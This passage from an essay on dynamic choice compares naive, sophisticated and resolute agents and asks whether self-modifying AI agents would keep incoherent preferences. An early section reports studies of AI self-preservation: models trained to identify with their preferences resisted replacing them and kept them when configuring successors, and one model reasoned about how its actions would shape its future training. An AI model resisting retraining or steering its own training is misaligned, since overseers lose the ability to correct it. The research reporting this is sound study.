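The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, and reasoning helped all three. No model changed its own preferences here. Reasoning made the same model's choices more coherent, which is another way to reduce losses without rewriting preferences.

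### Keeping a design by its own standards

An incoherent design may also look good to the agent that has it. The forum post *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports 4,200 trials in which five models received descriptions of what they were, some of them deliberately contradictory. The models then rated how much they would like to switch to various alternatives. On average, every coherent description scored higher than its contradictory counterpart. But in 36 of 48 setups, models given a contradictory description rated that description highest.

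GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this, since in every setup they preferred whatever description they had. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes explained them away, in one case as "productive". A contradictory description is not a preference cycle, and the models may partly have been following their instructions. Still, the result suggests that noticing an inconsistency doesn't always lead a model to want it removed.

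Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found a tendency in language models to protect their existing preferences. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its preferences. The training data did not specify what the model should want. Models trained to identify with their preferences were 24 percentage points more likely than the originals to reject a proposal to replace those preferences. When configuring a successor, they kept their own preferences in 96% of responses, compared with 98% for the untrained models. Hao and Ho tested only hypothetical choices in single conversations and never gave a model preferences that conflicted with each other. An incoherent agent with this tendency might resist repair, or it might accept a repair that it saw as preserving what it really wanted.

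In the 54 runs of *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and certain stated values persisted through the rewrites. GPT-4o's persisted through more than a hundred rounds, even though a judge could not tell its successive changes apart. The paper notes that stable wording doesn't guarantee stable behavior. It is even weaker evidence about whether the underlying preferences were coherent.

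The clearest sign of foresight comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary evaluations, the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. The evaluations didn't mention training, and the researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning. Their best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its actions.

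The model's reasoning resembles the first step of sophisticated choice, because it assumes that what it does now partly determines which design will act later. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers intended, though Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. Their examples don't show that the model's predictions were accurate, that its preferences were incoherent, or that it would give anything up to change those preferences.

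To test this directly, researchers could find a system that makes the choices in Tuesday or Wednesday, let it actually change its own discounting on Monday, and vary the price of the change. If the argument from foreseen loss is right, the system should buy the change at 1.5 and refuse it at 2.5. If a commitment to wait is also available for 0.5, the system should buy that instead and leave its preferences as they are.

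## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan against present preference

A resolute agent choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday would buy neither the rewrite nor the commitment. On Monday it plans to wait until Wednesday for the 30. On Tuesday it prefers to take the 16 but waits anyway, because it planned to. Since it can wait without changing its discounting or restricting its later options, it has no reason to pay for either.

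The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the model of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). As Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, resolute and sophisticated agents both foresee that their preferences will change. A sophisticated agent fits its plan to the choices it expects to make later, while a resolute agent picks the plan it now judges best and then follows it.

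Resolute choice gives up separability, which requires an agent partway through a tree to choose as it would if the same options were a new problem. If the resolute agent were first offered the 16 or the 30 on Tuesday, it would take the 16 instead of waiting.

An agent that is resolute in this sense keeps to its plan without outside help. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, therefore distinguishes resoluteness from what Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses would listen to the Sirens unbound and then sail home. Resolute people also avoid the expense or embarrassment that external constraints can bring.

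### A plan to gamble

McClennen designed resolute choice for agents that violate independence, like the people in Allais's example. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned that example into a series of events. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8:55 the agent says what it will choose if it draws a white ball, at 9:00 it draws, and at 9:05 it chooses. Suppose an orange ball pays nothing, and a white ball lets the agent choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

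At 8:55 the agent plans to gamble, because it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. At 9:05, with a white ball in its hand, it prefers $1 million for certain.

Under rank-dependent utility, a common model of such preferences, an agent values a prospect with a single prize by multiplying the prize's utility by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The weight is higher than the probability for small chances and lower for large ones. The illustrative curve in Hey and Panaccione's *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009) gives weights of about 0.19 for a 10% chance, 0.20 for 11% and 0.72 for 10/11. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 10 to $1 million and 13 to $5 million.

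| | Gamble | Take the million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.19 × 13 = 2.47 | 0.20 × 10 = 2.00 |
| After a white ball | 0.72 × 13 = 9.36 | 1 × 10 = 10.00 |

A naive agent plans to gamble but takes the million if it draws a white ball. A sophisticated agent also takes the million, as it expected to. Before the draw, both agents have a prospect worth 2.00, while a resolute agent, which gambles, has one worth 2.47.

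Suppose that, before the draw, the agent can buy a rewrite that will make it gamble. The sophisticated agent would pay any price that lowered the value of its prospect by less than 0.47. The naive and resolute agents would pay nothing because both already expect to gamble, though only the resolute agent's expectation is correct. A seller couldn't tell these two agents apart until one of them drew a white ball.

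In McClennen's own tree, the agent first chooses whether to enter or stay out. If it enters, it has a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. If it stays out, it has a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise gets $1. At the start, the agent most prefers the plan to enter and gamble, but if it got the choice, it would then prefer the certain $2,400. The naive agent enters planning to gamble but would take the $2,400, so each of its possible payments is $1 smaller than if it had stayed out. The sophisticated agent foresees this and stays out. Only the resolute agent carries out the plan that all three preferred at the start.

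### What each model gives up

McClennen uses separability and two other conditions to compare the models. Plan reduction requires an agent to rank plans exactly as it ranks their prospects. Dynamic consistency requires it to follow its adopted plan at each node. An agent with Allais's preferences can't satisfy all three conditions. Plan reduction leads it to adopt the plan to gamble, and dynamic consistency then requires it to gamble after a white ball. But separability requires it to choose as it would in a new problem, where it would take the million.

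| Model | Plan reduction | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

The sophisticated agent gives up plan reduction because its choice depends on how a plan is carried out. It would choose the gamble if it could make one choice at the start and leave the rest to a machine, but it treats that plan as unavailable if it has to make the second choice itself. A rewrite that fixes the later choice has the same effect as the machine and is worth 0.47 to this agent. The resolute agent treats both versions of the problem alike, so the machine has no value to it.

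### Refusing C while preferring it

In Three Offers, the resolute agent can keep design A for nothing. It plans to decline every offer and does so. At the last offer, it refuses to become C, although it prefers C to A.

In the other examples, the agent had a best plan on Monday, or at 8:55, and later kept to it despite a new preference. In Three Offers, the agent's preferences never change. It already preferred C to A when it planned to keep A, so it can't justify refusing C by pointing out that the plan once looked best.

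The Uncovered-Choice Rule allows the agent to plan to end with A, B or C, but each of these plans requires it to refuse something it prefers.

| Planned ending | What it must refuse | Its preference at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, at the third offer | C over A |
| C | B, at the second offer | B over C |
| B | The lock, at the first offer | A⁻ over B |

Paying for the lock is the only plan that requires no resolve, so the agent's reason for keeping to one of the other plans is that it can't avoid the fee without keeping to some plan. This reason is weaker than the one the agent has on Tuesday, and it doesn't favor A over B or C. An agent that happened to plan on becoming C would be just as resolute, and would not keep its original design.

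Resolve still protects the agent from the standard money pump. A resolute agent that plans to become C, then B, and stop there will refuse the final offer of A⁻, which the naive agent accepted. But in this pump the agent changes design before it completes the plan, so the protection also depends on whether each successor inherits its predecessor's resolve.

### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina reached a similar position by another route in 1989. He argued that a risk the agent has survived may still be relevant, even though it is over. After the white ball is drawn, his agent compares "an 89% risk of nothing, already borne, and then a million" with "the same risk, and then the gamble", rather than just a million with the gamble. It compared the same prospects before the draw, and it still prefers the gamble.

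His best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another toss, since his mother prefers tossing to giving Abigail the gift outright. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as much the same, because both keep to their plans and give up separability. Etchart-Vincent points out that Machina's agent needs no strength of will, because it still prefers what it planned when it reaches the choice node. Because of this difference, the two agents can choose differently in trees without chance events. "Three Offers" and "Tuesday or Wednesday" involve no risk, so Machina's argument gives the agent no reason to refuse C in the first or wait for the 30 in the second.

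The mother might not violate separability, since overruling a fair toss could itself make the outcome worse for her. An agent with Allais's preferences might have no comparable concern.

### Plans and regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different reason for keeping to plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his planning theory holds that a rational agent is under general pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it. The agent must also consider how it will see matters once the plan is complete and, other things equal, should not abandon the plan if it will regret doing so.

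Under this no-regret condition, a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 300 should stop there, because he will regret the result if he drops his plan whenever he prefers one more step.

The condition also supports waiting on Tuesday, because an agent that took the 16 would wish on Wednesday that it had the 30. It gives less guidance in the other cases. An agent that gambles after a white ball has a 1/11 chance of getting nothing, and would then wish it had taken the million. In Three Offers the agent could regret any ending, since it always prefers another one.

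In more recent work, Bratman suggests that the rational pressure may apply to the preferences themselves. An agent that prefers to abandon a good plan would then have reason to change that preference, which looks much more like self-modification than acting against it does.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that a prior plan matters so much. Someone who surfs the web while writing a memo has to stop in time to finish it, but doesn't have to choose a stopping time in advance. Similarly, if the self-torturer planned to stop at 300 and stopped at 310, he hasn't obviously done anything irrational, as long as 310 is a setting he can accept.

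### The pragmatic argument

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend resoluteness by pointing to its results. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One has crops to harvest next week and the other a week later, and both would do better working together. The farmer with the later harvest will help only if she expects help in return. But the other farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her. Once his own crops are in, helping her would take work and bring him no benefit.

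If he judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he won't help her. She knows this, so both harvest alone.

Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood what he has reason to do. Suppose his neighbor can recognize a sincere assurance and won't act without one. The farmer would do best to give her a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't choose that as a single course of action, because being sincere includes intending to keep his word. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honor it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has sufficient reason to help when the time comes. More generally, Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when this leads to an act that does not serve them best.

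One could reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in the farmer's position. Gauthier answers that rationality does not limit what someone can do in the way weakness might. The farmer can help, and he would if he had sufficient reason.

A more serious objection, which Gauthier associates with Derek Parfit, is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber leaves. The man was rational to take the drug, even though what he says under its influence is irrational. Similarly, the farmer might benefit from believing that he has reason to return the help, even if the belief is false.

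This disagreement affects whether an agent that can modify itself has reason to make itself resolute. On Parfit's view, an agent that sees the advantages of resolve may have such a reason, and its successor would then benefit from choosing irrationally. On Gauthier's view, a rational agent is already resolute where resolve serves it best, so it doesn't need to modify itself. Gauthier admits that, because an agent's perspective changes over time, even successfully acting on its reasons can't guarantee that its life will go as well as possible.

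### What the later self gains

McClennen applies the argument to a single agent at different times. He thinks resolve is feasible when the earlier and later selves can both expect to benefit from it. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
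|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Irene now | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Value to Irene later | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene can't rely on herself to keep to the diet, she will have her jaw wired. The earlier and later Irene both prefer the diet to that, so both gain if she can be resolute. Piper suggests that the later Irene may keep to the diet out of gratitude and relief. But by then the earlier Irene has already decided against the wiring, and the later Irene can get a payoff of 5 by abandoning the diet.

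McClennen's condition gives an odd result when applied to Tuesday or Wednesday. Suppose first that Monday's agent cannot control Tuesday's. Tuesday's agent then gets the 16 without resolve and the 30 with it. It values the 30 at only 15, so cooperating leaves it worse off.

Now suppose that Monday's agent could rewrite itself to wait for Wednesday's reward, but that doing so would reduce the reward from 30 to 26. Without resolve, it would rewrite itself, since by Monday's weights the 26 is worth about 8.67 (26/3) and the 16 is worth only 8. By Tuesday's original weights, the 26 is worth 13. A resolute agent waits without the rewrite and gets the full 30, which is worth 10 by Monday's weights and 15 by Tuesday's, so both selves gain. Tuesday's self benefits from resolve only because Monday's self could have chosen the rewrite.

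### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests the limits of the pragmatic argument. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays tomorrow morning, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not arrange any outside incentive or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

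A sophisticated agent can't win the money. It foresees that by the afternoon it will have no reason to drink, so it can't intend to. A naive agent might do best, because if it never asks whether it will keep to its plan, it can win the money by sincerely planning to drink, and then change its mind. A resolute agent collects the money and drinks.

Gauthier and McClennen accept that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is widespread agreement that the self-torturer should resist going up one more setting, but not about whether to drink the toxin.

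The two cases differ in what the agent achieves by keeping to its plan. Gambling after a white ball completes the prospect that the agent wanted beforehand, which it could not have had without gambling. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, because the intention has already earned the money. Bratman's condition also separates the cases, since someone who took the million and didn't drink the toxin would have little to regret. An agent could therefore keep to the plan to gamble without accepting that it should drink.

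Self-modification would make the toxin puzzle easy. A program could install a routine that guaranteed it would drink the toxin, then collect the million and put up with the illness. But Kavka rules out this kind of device, and the program's success would not show that drinking was rational.

### Whether an agent can be resolute

The toxin puzzle also raises doubts about whether anyone can be resolute. A sophisticated agent avoids temptation, but a resolute one has to face it and act against its own preference. Resolve may also be a state of mind that people can't reach by trying. Etchart-Vincent reports this doubt from the philosopher Jon Elster, who described other such states, including falling asleep and being spontaneous.

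One reply, from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, is that people make private rules and treat every temptation as a test of the rule. Giving in once sets a precedent that makes the next lapse more likely, so each refusal helps protect all the later choices the rule covers.

This may well describe how willpower works, but it doesn't fully defend McClennen. If breaking a rule makes later lapses more likely, those lapses are future consequences, and an agent that accepts separability can follow the rule to avoid them. The reply also fails if Tuesday's choice is the only one of its kind.

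Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) proposes a compromise among successive selves. If the first self dictated a plan, later selves might not obey it, and finding the best plan would mean comparing every possible one. Jaffray thinks some cooperation is plausible because the selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from each other. He wants them at least to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan never does worse and sometimes does better.

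Sophisticated choice can fail this test. In Jaffray's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent dislikes unknown odds. After a coin toss, it can bet on red or on a second color, which is black if the coin lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. A winning bet pays 100, and a bet on the second color also earns a small bonus, say 2, whether it wins or loses.

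Before the toss, the plan to bet on the other color either way has a clear 1/3 chance of winning, so the bonus makes it the best plan. After the toss, that plan means betting on one color with unclear odds, and the agent prefers red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and settles in advance for a bet that wins in exactly the same cases as its favorite plan but has a bonus of only 1. It therefore gives up 1 whatever the coin and the urn produce.

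Jaffray considers several degrees of cooperation. At a minimum, each self makes only choices that belong to some undominated plan. This protects the agent from money pumps, but choices from different undominated plans can still combine into a dominated one. With unlimited cooperation, every self accepts a complete undominated plan, however strongly it prefers something else. This always works, but Jaffray finds it unrealistic. With limited cooperation, each self accepts a small loss, up to some maximum, relative to the best plan it could otherwise secure. If no undominated plan keeps every self's loss within that maximum, cooperation fails.

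We can use a limit of this kind to measure how much resolve a plan requires. Tuesday's agent gives up 1 by waiting, and the agent with the white ball gives up 0.64 by gambling. If Tuesday's agent will accept a loss of up to 2, it waits for the 30. If Wednesday's reward were 26, Monday's agent would still prefer to wait, by 8.67 to 8, but Tuesday's agent would have to give up 3 and would refuse. Monday's agent would again want a rewrite, though it would now give up less than 0.67 to get it. In this example, lowering Wednesday's reward increases the resolve that waiting requires and reduces what waiting achieves.

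### How people choose

Economists have tested how often people behave resolutely. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, some with the same structure as McClennen's. In one, subjects could enter for a 25% chance of choosing between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, or stay out and take a slightly improved version of the £30 plan. The students also bid for the trees in sealed auctions, which showed how much they expected to get from each.

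Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. But choices in such experiments are noisy. Hey and Lotito note that people asked the same question twice answer differently roughly 25–35% of the time.

Hey and Panaccione used a different task with 71 subjects in Rome, mostly students. In each of 27 problems, subjects divided €40 between left and right, and the computer then chose a side at random. They divided the money on that side between left and right again, and the computer made another random choice. One problem, picked at random, determined what each subject earned.

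The table shows the predictions for someone with the weighting curve from the gambling example, in a problem with a 60% chance of left at the first stage and then an 80% chance of left again. The last column shows how many subjects each model fitted best over all 27 problems.

| Model | First puts on left | Then puts on left | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 of €40 | €13.80 of €20.00 | 7 (10%) |
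| Naive | €28.88 of €40 | €19.93 of €28.88 | 9 (13%) |
| Resolute | €28.88 of €40 | €23.32 of €28.88 | 39 (55%) |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 of €40 | €17.04 of €24.69 | 16 (23%) |

Naive and resolute subjects start with the same division because they have the same plan. At the second stage, the naive subject reconsiders and puts 69% of the remaining money on left, as the myopic and sophisticated subjects do. The resolute subject puts 81% there, as planned.

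For 35 of the 71 subjects, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the remaining 36, 61% were resolute. In simulations, the method misclassified myopic subjects as resolute in 12 of 100 runs. But resolute choice was more common among the 35 subjects whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility: 69% of them were resolute and 20% were sophisticated.

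Several differences between the experiments could explain why resolute subjects form a clear majority only in the second. Hey and Lotito did not include a myopic type, so they had to fit anyone who ignored the future into another category. Their subjects mostly chose between two branches, which reveals less about preferences than dividing a sum of money does. Hey and Panaccione consider their own design simpler and more informative. The subjects also came from different universities. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

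Hey and Panaccione were surprised to find so many resolute people, since their software presented each problem one stage at a time and never displayed the overall chances of the final outcomes. But keeping to a plan in this task may not take much willpower. The second decision could follow the first within a minute or so, with no strong temptation in between. A subject with the preferences Machina described would also divide the money exactly as a resolute one does, but would still prefer the planned division at the second stage. Some of the 39 may therefore have kept to their plans without acting against a preference.

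## Six ways of being resolute, and which of them are self-modifications

Theories of resolute choice also differ over whether keeping to a plan means acting against a present preference. Gustafsson finds six versions of resoluteness in the literature and argues that none of them makes incoherent preferences defensible. For an agent that can rewrite itself, another question is whether adopting a plan already changes its design.

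The versions are easiest to compare at the last of the Three Offers. The agent has planned to keep design A and has declined both the lock and design B. It can now become C, which it prefers to A.

| Version | What adopting a plan involves | At the third offer |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | The agent follows the plan even if it prefers not to | It refuses C while preferring it |
| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan at every later node | It refuses C because it now prefers A |
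| Constraint | It loses the ability to deviate | It cannot accept C |
| Second-Order | Its ordinary preferences stay the same, but a preference for steadfastness moves it to follow the plan | It refuses C in order to be steadfast |
| Fine-Grained | It prefers to stick to the plan, and outcomes include whether it did | It refuses C because it prefers "A, plan kept" to "C, plan broken" |
| Conservative | It follows the plan as long as it does not prefer not to | It becomes C |

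### Refusing what one prefers

An agent that waits on Tuesday while preferring the 16 is resolute in the Counter-Preferential way. Gustafsson considers this irrational. Final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so its preference for C over A already reflects anything that might favor keeping the plan. If the agent still prefers C on balance, he sees no remaining justification for refusing C.

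In Gauthier's defense of resolute choice, as Thoma explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), an agent should keep to its resolution unless it will do worse by acting on it than it would have done if it had never made one. In that case, it may do as it likes.

Without a plan, a sophisticated agent in Three Offers pays for the lock and ends with A⁻. It prefers A and C to A⁻, so a plan to end with either passes Gauthier's test. A plan to end with B fails, because the agent prefers A⁻ to B. The test is therefore stricter than the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which permits all three plans.

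The test also applies to an example in Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people are on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other escapes by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat too, but later revised his view. Under the test, the threatened person should hand over the coconut, because death is worse than never having acquired the disposition.

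Gustafsson replies to Gauthier that the comparison with A⁻ matters only while the agent is deciding whether to adopt a plan. By the third offer, A⁻ is no longer available and the alternative to A is C.

Thoma objects to Gauthier on different grounds. In her example, someone plans to watch one episode of a TV show during a coffee break, but will want a second once she has seen the first. Without resolving to stop after one, she would have watched none. Gauthier thinks she should keep to her plan because, even after the first episode, she prefers one to none. But by then she would rather have a way of deliberating that allowed her two. So if her preferences determine which way of deliberating is best, the best way changes when her preferences change.

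The preferences in Three Offers never change, so that objection doesn't apply. But they are cyclic, so there is still no best way of deliberating. At every point, the agent prefers a way of deliberating that leads to C over one that leads to A, one that leads to B over one that leads to C, and one that leads to A over one that leads to B. Gauthier's argument can give the agent a reason to do better than A⁻, but it can't determine which plan to adopt.

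The best reply to Gustafsson about cycles comes from Thoma's later paper *Preferences* (2024), which discusses Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well*. Andreou defends acting against preference by appeal to categories such as "good" and "terrible". On her view, rationality forbids a series of choices that ends in a lower category than the agent could have reached, even if the agent preferred every step. The self-torturer may therefore have to stop at a setting while preferring the next one.

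Thoma thinks preferences alone can support much the same conclusion. She applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the series as a whole, which rules out A⁻ and leaves A, B and C. An agent following this rule will sometimes have to refuse something it prefers. But that would happen even if it chose just once from A, B, C and A⁻, because for each option there is another it prefers. So refusing C at the third offer is no stranger than picking A from the full list.

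Gustafsson could reply that only A and C remain at the third offer, and that the same rule then requires C. So the disagreement is about separability, and about whether a rule for choosing applies to the whole tree or only to what the agent can still reach. Thoma's argument shows that an agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse things it prefers in any case, which makes the Counter-Preferential version look less peculiar, but it doesn't show that separability is false.

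She also argues that preferences can be mistaken. People usually form them late in deliberation, as a summary of what they like and dislike about each option, and the summary can be wrong. This explains why an agent shouldn't choose A⁻ over A even if it preferred A⁻, because A⁻ is worse in one respect and better in none. It explains less well why an agent shouldn't choose C over A. The program that compares versions of itself on speed, accuracy and running cost prefers C to A because C is better on two of the three, and it has equally good grounds for the other two preferences in the cycle.

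### Coming to prefer the plan

On the Revision Approach, the agent has no conflict at the third offer. By then it prefers A to C, so it refuses C, as anyone with its preferences would. Gustafsson replies that an agent that escapes the pump by changing its preferences concedes his point, which is also his reply to agents that drop their cyclic preferences outright. He is therefore unworried by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped over and over, because if they revise their preferences to make it stop, they have learned the lesson of the argument.

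How much the agent revises its preferences depends on the plan. Suppose it adopts a plan just before the first offer and changes only the preferences it has to change.

| Plan | Preference it must reverse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | C over A | A coherent ranking: A, B, C |
| Become C | B over C | A coherent ranking: C, A, B |
| Become B | A⁻ over B | The cycle of A, B and C remains |

An agent that plans to keep A or become C has carried out one of the repairs that would have made it coherent. An agent that plans to become B only needs to stop preferring A⁻ to B, so it can follow its plan and still have cyclic preferences. But it still prefers A to B, so there should be some smaller fee at which it would again rather pay to lock A than become B.

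A defender might say that revising a preference is sometimes just making up one's mind. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes resolving a hard choice as a change from having no preference to having one. Its example is a student of Sartre's who remakes himself by deciding, after deliberation, to join the fight. According to the paper, an AI agent with given objectives probably has no known way of doing this.

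Gustafsson answers that an agent which hasn't yet compared two options may have no gap, because its preference is whatever ranking it would form if it compared them. If it would then rank neither option at least as high as the other, the gap is real, and closing it is a revision. In Three Offers this hardly matters, because the agent has already compared C with A and prefers C.

### Being unable to deviate

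Gustafsson's first objection to the Constraint Approach is that it is wrong about what agents are able to do. Someone who has resolved to turn down dessert can still eat it. Making a plan may settle what a person will do, but it doesn't normally remove their ability to do something else.

The objection is weaker for software. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets aside problems of self-control by assuming that an AI assistant, unlike a human, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, as long as the person it assists can't switch it off. A program that deletes its code for accepting an offer can no longer accept it unless someone puts the code back.

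But deleting the code is something the program does, which leads to Gustafsson's second objection. A decision tree should show all of the agent's choices, so an agent that constrains itself has taken a branch that the original tree didn't contain. Ulysses, for example, can't get the benefit of the ropes on a branch where he sails untied.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat commitment this way in their work on agents biased toward the present. In one of their models, a commitment device deletes steps from the network, as a deadline deletes the option of doing a task later. In another, the agent incurs a cost during a planning phase and spreads an equal amount of reward along the route it wants its later selves to take. The second device helps in some networks, but in others the agent still gets only an exponentially small share of the best possible reward. Both devices change the problem the agent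 has to solve.

Three Offers already includes a constraint the agent can buy, the lock. An agent that could constrain itself for free just by adopting a plan would never need to buy it.

### Wanting to be steadfast

On the Second-Order Approach, the agent still prefers C to A but also has a preference about its own conduct, which overrides the first. In Gustafsson's example from the standard money pump, the agent prefers A⁻ to B but refuses to swap B for A⁻ at the last offer because it could have had A.

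He objects that the axioms of expected utility apply to an agent's overall preferences. If the wish to be steadfast is strong enough to decide what the agent does, it belongs among those preferences, and a second level is unnecessary.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* cites a theory of welfare by George (2001) that uses second-order preferences to deal with changing preferences. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke has a view about which of her preferences are good to have, and someone who cares about her welfare might take that view into account. This is a reason to distinguish her first-order from her second-order preferences when judging how well her life is going, but it doesn't explain how she could rationally act against what she prefers overall.

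A program could separate the levels in its code, with one component that ranks designs and another that vetoes any departure from a plan. The veto would either reflect the program's overall preferences, and so be part of them, or override them, which is the Counter-Preferential version again.

The Fine-Grained Approach puts steadfastness in the agent's preferences, where Gustafsson says it should go. At the third offer, the agent chooses between "A, plan kept" and "C, plan broken". It may prefer the first, even though it would prefer C to A if it had made no plan. If it does, it can refuse C without acting against any preference.

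Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. Any reasons the agent had for adopting the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and merely having adopted the plan gives it no new reason to follow it. Leaving the plan aside, the agent prefers C to A now, as it did when it made the plan. He acknowledges that his reply goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which would let agents care about anything.

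Giving the agent an overriding preference against being money pumped doesn't preserve design A either. Once the agent has declined the lock, it can no longer pay for what it could have kept, so the new preference doesn't affect its choices at the second and third offers. It would become C at the third and therefore B at the second. At the first, it compares "A⁻, pumped" with "B, not pumped" and picks B. It avoids the fee but ends up with a design it would like less than A⁻ if it didn't mind being pumped. Gustafsson adds that the agent knows from the start that it won't keep A, so it should already treat A as lost.

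### How finely to describe an outcome

Without Gustafsson's restriction on what agents may care about, an outcome could include anything about how the agent reached it, including which other options it had. The three preferences in the cycle would then concern six different outcomes, so they would not form a cycle.

| Choice | Outcome it prefers | Utility | Outcome it rejects | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
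| A or B | A, when B was available | 1 | B, when A was available | 0 |
| B or C | B, when C was available | 1 | C, when B was available | 0 |
| C or A | C, when A was available | 1 | A, when C was available | 0 |

A single fixed utility function now fits all three choices, so the agent is coherent by definition, even though nothing about it has changed. The same method would make any other agent coherent, because no outcome appears in more than one choice and so no two preferences can conflict. In the discussion under the 2023 forum post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, crediting Rohin Shah, makes the related point that someone who sees only an agent's decisions and knows nothing about its preferences can interpret any behavior as maximizing expected utility.

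To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. If a rational agent wouldn't care whether the option it turned down was B or C, then "A, when B was available" and "A, when C was available" are the same outcome, which can't have a utility of both 1 and 0. If the same holds for B and C, the preferences are cyclic again.

A finer description of the outcomes can still work for an agent that really does mind breaking its plans. In Tuesday or Wednesday, the 16 is worth 16 on Tuesday and the 30 is worth 15. Suppose that breaking a plan makes an outcome worth 2 less to the agent. Taking the 16 is then worth 14, so the agent prefers to wait as planned. The description also makes predictions that could turn out false. If Tuesday's payment were 18, the agent would take it, because 18 − 2 is more than 15. The agent should also be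 reluctant to make plans that it expects to break. The description would not fit an agent well if it kept its plans however much it was offered to break them, and showed no such reluctance.

This agent is still incoherent, because it discounts by 1/(1 + t) as before and its ranking of the two payments still reverses whenever it has no plan. An agent that has cyclic preferences and cares about plans is also still incoherent, because it accepts C in exchange for A when it has made no plan. So the finer description leaves incoherence possible if it adds only a limited concern that the agent shows in other choices. If it adds whatever is needed to make each choice count as coherent, it rules out incoherence by definition and predicts nothing.

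Whether an agent can rationally have such a concern is less clear than Gustafsson suggests. Many people value keeping resolutions that no one else knows about, and it seems harsh to call them all irrational. But for a program, the concern conflicts with modification-independence, the assumption that its utility function scores only what happens in the world. Whether the program has broken a plan depends on what it had privately resolved to do, which could differ between two runs with exactly the same events outside the program.

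### A plan that gives way to preference

The Conservative Approach requires much less of the agent. Since the agent prefers C to A, it has no obligation to keep to its plan at the third offer, and it becomes C. An agent with foresight expects to abandon the plan, so it pays for the lock at the start and never reaches the third offer. A Conservative plan makes a difference only when the agent has no preference for abandoning it.

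Because this version never requires an agent to act against a preference, Gustafsson can't object to it as he does to the Counter-Preferential one. He asks what would be irrational about deviating from the plan. If the agent doesn't prefer following the plan, having once adopted it seems to give the agent no reason to continue. He notes that Wlodek Rabinowicz, who proposed the idea, may have meant only that an agent can rationally expect to follow its plans in such cases. That weaker claim is compatible with separability.

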